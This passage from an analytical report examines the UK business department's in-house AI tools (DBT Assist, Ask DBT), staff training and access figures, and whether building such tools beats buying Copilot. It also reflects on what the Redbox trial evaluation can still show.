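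Mills and Chernbumroong reported less manual work and faster access to information, but gave no measurements of either. They also acknowledged that real data is "messy". This could lead DBT Assist to miss important records. For example, if DBT has met a company five times but someone filed one meeting under the parent company's name, DBT Assist might summarise the other four accurately, with correct citations, and leave the adviser unaware of the fifth. An adviser searching by hand could miss it too, so the right test is whether DBT Assist finds more of the relevant records than a person does in the time available.

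The third named tool, the Negotiation Planner, was still in development in February 2026. Dennen and Chernbumroong described it only as a tool for trade precedents. Presumably a negotiator would enter an issue, such as tariffs on car parts, and get examples of how earlier agreements dealt with it.

### Ask DBT and staff training

DBT also built a separate tool, Ask DBT, for questions about its intranet. Staff had trouble finding the right page among perhaps thousands of policies and notices, and support teams kept answering the same questions.

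*Introducing Ask DBT* (Revell, June 2026) explains that a user types a question in plain English and gets an answer drawn entirely from intranet content, with links to the source pages. Typical questions are about IT equipment, travel and expenses.

More than 30% of the people in the Ask DBT trial used the tool, and it answered 61% of queries immediately. For the rest, it can point users to pages with more information. Neither figure measures accuracy, since an immediate answer about travel expenses can still be wrong. Revell did not give the size of the trial group.

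Ask DBT should be much easier to test than Redbox was, because everyone asks about the same collection of pages. Evaluators could write 100 common questions, agree on the correct answers with the teams responsible, and repeat the test whenever the developers change the model. Bad answers can also show the department which intranet pages are unclear or out of date.

The department had been paying for AI training since well before the launch. Ingham (2026), in *Whitehall's AI playbook*, lists courses from 2023 to 2026 based on a freedom of information response, including "AI Fundamentals" and "AI Law, Policing and Governance". Universities taught some of the training, and digital and data teams had subscriptions to the online platforms Pluralsight and O'Reilly. Ingham presents this as a plan to train staff before introducing tools. The dates are consistent with that, but these were general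 and specialist courses spread over several years, and Ingham gives no attendance figures. They are therefore poor evidence that the typical Ask DBT user had learned to check its answers.

### Who has access now

By September 2025, the department had made approved AI tools and training available to nearly 4,000 officials, according to *Department for Business and Trade*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Dearden, 2025). This figure, the latest for access across the department, is about twenty times the number in the Redbox trial, but it covers all approved tools and includes everyone with access, whether or not they used them. The developers' 2026 posts about DBT Assist do not include a number of users.

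In April 2026 the same minister confirmed that staff used both Copilot and DBT Assist for first drafts, summaries and research, and that department policy required human review of the output (Dearden, 2026, *Department for Business and Trade*). By June, ministers and special advisers also had access to both tools, and the department did not routinely permit public chatbots, according to another of her answers (Dearden, 2026, *Department for Business and Trade*). This restriction on chatbots was stricter than before Redbox, when staff could use public models for unclassified material.

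BIST took over the tools that July. Apolitical, a website where public servants share their work, describes DBT Assist as BIST's suite of AI tools and notes that the department has not yet renamed all its products. Apolitical's page on the intranet tool, *Ask DBT*, also uses the old name, so BIST staff may still be using both products under their DBT names.

### Building or buying

Dennen and Chernbumroong argue that the most valuable AI tools in government are tailored to a particular profession rather than as general as possible, connect to the department's systems and support human experts. Revell adds that an in-house tool has no licence fees, and that the department controls when and how it changes. Boyse and colleagues also argue, on political grounds, that governments should have their own open tools so that they depend less on outside suppliers.

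The department has offered little evidence for the first of these claims, mainly an adviser's praise for the Submissions Checker, the developers' account of the Data Hub connection and the early figures for Ask DBT. None of this evidence compares a specialised tool with Copilot on the same task. Dennen and Chernbumroong themselves advise departments to measure carefully before claiming efficiency gains.

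Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, drew the opposite conclusion from Redbox. In a letter reported in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), he listed it among internal pilots that DSIT had closed. He wrote that "more modern, widely available platforms" had superseded several of them. A company that sells an assistant to thousands of organisations can spread the cost of improving it across all of them, while a department that builds its own avoids licensing costs but has to pay developers to keep up.

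HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, chose to buy Copilot. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that the rollout began with 32,000 licences in 2025, rising to 50,000 in 2026. Staff must complete a 90-minute course before using their licence. Based on its pilot, HMRC projected that Copilot would save two million hours a year. If that figure assumed 50,000 users, each would save 40 hours a year, or about ten minutes per working day.

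DBT did both. Where officials already have Copilot, using it to summarise another paper costs the department little or nothing extra, so DBT Assist is worth maintaining only if it does something Copilot can't do or does worse. A general chat page is the hardest part to justify. The Submissions Checker is harder to judge, because an official might get similar comments by giving Copilot the department's guidance on good submissions. DBT could find out by having experienced officials mark both sets of comments without knowing which tool had produced them.

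The Data Hub connection has the strongest case for being built in-house, because no supplier can sell a ready-made product that fits the department's own records and access rules. But the department doesn't need to build a whole assistant to have that connection. i.AI now offers Lex, its search tool for UK law, as a service that officials can connect to an assistant they already have, such as Copilot. DBT's MCP server can also work with other AI applications in the department. A department could therefore buy the assistant and build only the connections to its data, which would keep most of the benefit of specialisation and leave much less software to maintain.

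In May 2026, departments were still waiting for central advice on this choice. DSIT had planned to publish its Digital Sourcing Strategy, which would cover when government should build technology and when it should buy it, at the end of March, but paused it. Global Government Forum reported that Murray's letter gave no new publication date.

### Reading the evaluation 18 months later

The evaluation appeared on 28 September 2026, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade listed both itself and DBT as the publishers. The department's name had changed since the trial, as had much else.

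| | During the trial | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department | DBT | BIST |
| Name of the tool | Redbox@DBT | DBT Assist |
| i.AI's original Redbox | In use and growing | Retired |
| How users begin | With a chat | With a task-specific tool or a chat |
| Sources besides uploaded documents | GOV.UK and Wikipedia | Government sources, the web and Data Hub |
| Citations | To documents | To specific pages |
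| Language model | Claude 3 Sonnet | Not named in the developers' 2026 posts |

The developers have probably replaced Claude 3 Sonnet, which dates from early 2024. It solved only about half the problems in a test of harder mathematics, according to DBT's published figures. The best models of late 2026 have solved research problems that had been open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

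The evaluation's findings on the quality of Redbox's answers are therefore a poor guide to DBT Assist. Some weaknesses may have persisted after the model was replaced, however, because even a better LLM cannot summarise a passage that the search step leaves out. Evidence about users, such as which documents they chose to upload and whether they checked the results, should also remain relevant for longer.

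Time savings are harder to carry over to DBT Assist, because the alternative has changed as well. In the winter of 2024 most people in the department had no approved AI tool for sensitive papers, so the natural comparison was with working by hand. An official in late 2026 is more likely to be choosing between DBT Assist and Copilot. Even an exact measurement of the time Redbox@DBT saved over unaided reading and drafting would not settle which of the two to use.
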